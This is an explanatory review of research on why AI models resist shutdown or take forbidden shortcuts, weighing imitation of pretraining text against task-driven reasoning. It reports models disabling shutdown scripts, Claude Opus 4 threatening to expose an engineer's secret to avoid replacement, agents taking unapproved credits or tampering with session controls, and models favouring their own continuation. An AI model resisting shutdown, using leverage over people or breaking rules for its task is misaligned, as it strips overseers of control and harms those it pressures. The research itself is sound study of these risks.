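The most direct test of imitation is to change a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most documents about AI removed, which made up about 9% of the text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

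The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action always offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents described situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios. The rest were held out, with no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Bad action chosen, scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Bad action chosen, held-out scenarios |
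|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Since the models had no post-training and differed mainly in their training text, this is good evidence that what people write about AI affects how a base model predicts an AI assistant will act. The held-out scenarios are more informative, because the models were trained on thousands of documents about each of the other scenarios. On the held-out ones, stories of good behaviour had a large effect and extra stories of bad behaviour had none.

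The figures are weaker evidence of a drive for self-preservation. The model trained on ordinary text picked the bad action somewhat less often than the 50% expected from random choice. It also chose only between two written options, and these models are too weak for realistic tests in which they could act on a plan. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

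Part of the effect survived instruction tuning and preference training. On scenarios like those in the synthetic documents, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to the behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. They did not try reinforcement learning on graded problems.

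Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own model Claude Opus 4. In a 2025 safety test, the model learned that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible had a secret, and it often threatened to reveal the secret. The testers had left it only two real options, to accept replacement or make the threat, and Anthropic found that it generally preferred ethical means when it had them (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic later attributed the behaviour largely to gaps in safety training, which had let the model fall back on what it learned in pretraining. It had also considered whether its training had rewarded such behaviour by accident, or whether other training had generalised badly.

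Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It said that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. The Next Web (2026) called this, on one reading, the simplest possible explanation, because the test resembled the stories and the model continued them. However, web text also describes many people who make threats to protect their jobs, so a model falling back on pretraining could instead be imitating those people or reasoning about a situation as they would.

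### The shutdown dispute

Other tests suggest that self-preservation comes from the task rather than the stories. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, gave models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that fetching the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Palisade's first report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance but often didn't end it in OpenAI's reasoning models.

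*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over any other cut its rate to 2%. The researchers were surprised that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their rules. In some conditions, a model ignored it 97% of the time.

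Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the causes of apparent self-preservation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran a shutdown test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it immediately fetched the next problem, so even looking around first was a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs with no advance warning, and in 84% when the user had told it to allow a shutdown. In the remaining runs, its reasoning focused on ways to complete the task or save its progress, and often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

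The researchers then told the model that allowing shutdown came before everything else, and that it should still keep fetching problems. It complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and when the shutdown request came only after it had finished the task. The same clarified instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini.

These results are strong evidence against a powerful survival drive, which should have appeared when the models faced replacement or had nothing left to do. They don't show whether the models resisted because they misread their instructions or because of means-end reasoning, since both explanations predict that resistance will stop in these conditions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also accept that a mild preference for survival could remain, and that a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe it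 is in danger.

One commenter on the post objected that staying on to finish a task is exactly what the convergence argument predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweighed the reasoning. Another distinguished this narrow convergence, tied to the task at hand, from a general tendency toward self-preservation that reinforcement learning might instil. Only the narrow kind has good support from these experiments. Still, a model that disables a shutdown script because it has inferred that it would otherwise fail its task has an instrumental goal in the full sense, even if it has no goal of surviving afterwards.

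### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that do not

To separate means-end reasoning from misreading, researchers need tests in which the rules are clear and only the usefulness of breaking them changes. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven office-like computer tasks for *Instrumental Choices*, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent faces a budget shortfall, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. In others, the agent could tamper with the controls that would end its session. They ran ten models three times on each of the eight versions of each task, for a total of 1,680 runs.

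The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The overall rate differs slightly from the rate of rule-breaking because two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut.

| Version of the task | Shortcut taken, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
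| Permitted and useful | about 17 |
| Permitted but useless | about 1 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Breaking the rules was then the only way to finish the task, but most models still usually left it unfinished. Describing the task as critical had no effect on average, and adding language about existential stakes had almost none. This is some evidence against a simple version of the imitation explanation, since dramatic stakes should make the scenario more like the fiction being imitated.

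When the shortcut was permitted, models took it at a rate 7.6 points lower if it was useless than if it helped with the task. A reluctance to break rules can't explain this difference, because both versions allowed the shortcut. If models were copying a familiar pattern of grabbing resources or keeping themselves running, the two rates should have been similar. Usefulness for the task therefore explains much of the behaviour, though the useless shortcut may also have looked less like anything people write about.

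Misreading explains less of the behaviour here than in the maths test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set out the limits, though opening a document doesn't prove that the model understood it. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and a blocked procedure, a reminder of the policy reduced the shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, and so did offering an approved way to report the problem.

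### Self-preservation without a task

Some self-preserving behaviour is harder to explain by an unfinished task. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether a better-performing system should replace an existing one. Models in the role of the existing system tended to favour themselves if the rival was only slightly better, while most models in the role of the candidate favoured themselves with any advantage. The bias shrank as the performance gap grew. People often judge evidence about themselves this way, so imitation is a natural explanation, but a weak drive from post-training would also fit.

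A University of California study reported by Fortune (2026) found that models also acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human text, in which people protect their families and even strangers. A drive for a model's own survival would not easily explain this behavior, unless the model counted the others as versions of itself.

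*Survive at All Costs* (2026) addresses the concern that such tests suggest risky actions to the model. It removed those actions from the list of choices, then removed the list altogether, and models under threat still behaved badly at comparable rates. The models could therefore produce the actions without being shown them. But the prompts still described a threat to the model's survival, and a model trained on many stories about such threats would also have learned what characters tend to do in them.

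### What later training changes

Before most of these tests were run, Richard Ngo and colleagues argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that training itself would strengthen such behaviour. They reasoned that a capable model with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. This would earn it high reward, so training would reinforce the misaligned goals that led it to behave well.

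Early evidence came from a 2022 study in which Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on large sets of questions written by language models. Larger models expressed more desire to gain resources and preserve their goals, and more reinforcement learning from human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. The study measured stated desires, and a chatbot trained to sound like a person might express them without acting on them.

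In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues asked whether models trained more directly by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more often than models trained on human feedback. Comparing finished models can't settle this by itself, because the models also differ in data, size and safety training. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that He's benchmark is narrow and partly measures what models can do rather than what they tend to do.

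Palisade has suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding is partly responsible for models' resistance to shutdown, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). This is plausible because such training rewards models for finishing tasks and usually doesn't reward them for stopping when asked. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, which shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a goal, although the goal in that case was a grader's approval rather than survival.

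Developers can deliberately use post-training to instil self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on single replies that treat the model's continued operation as valuable. The behaviour carried over to longer conversations. When a user repeatedly asked one of these models for a short incident note, it also recommended keeping itself available, citing its knowledge of past problems. Developers don't normally train on such replies, so this result doesn't show what caused the behaviour in other models.

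### How much comes from pretraining

Pretraining gives a model the idea of self-preservation and some inclination to attribute it to AI systems. Tice's experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of that inclination comes from writing about AI. Removing most of that writing from the training data cut bad choices on the held-out scenarios from 40% to 22%. No comparable figure exists for a capable agent that can act on its choices.

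Differences between finished models suggest that post-training largely determines how often the behaviour appears. Companies pretrain on broadly similar web text, yet the two Gemini models took shortcuts in about 17% of runs and two other models in none. These results don't show whether post-training created the behaviour in the Gemini models or removed it from the others.

The best-supported cause of resistance to shutdown is an unfinished task, and this seems to require both pretraining and post-training. Pretraining can teach a model that a machine can't finish its work once it is off. But a base model given a list of maths problems may continue the list with more problems, and models learn to treat the list as a job to complete mostly through post-training. The evidence for a separate drive to survive, from either stage, is much weaker.

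Repeating Tice's experiment with larger models would give a better estimate if each version received the same reinforcement learning and was tested on both useful and useless shortcuts. If writing about AI is the main cause, the model that never read it should take fewer shortcuts of both kinds. If means-end reasoning is the main cause, all four versions should take the useful shortcuts at similar rates and mostly ignore the useless ones.
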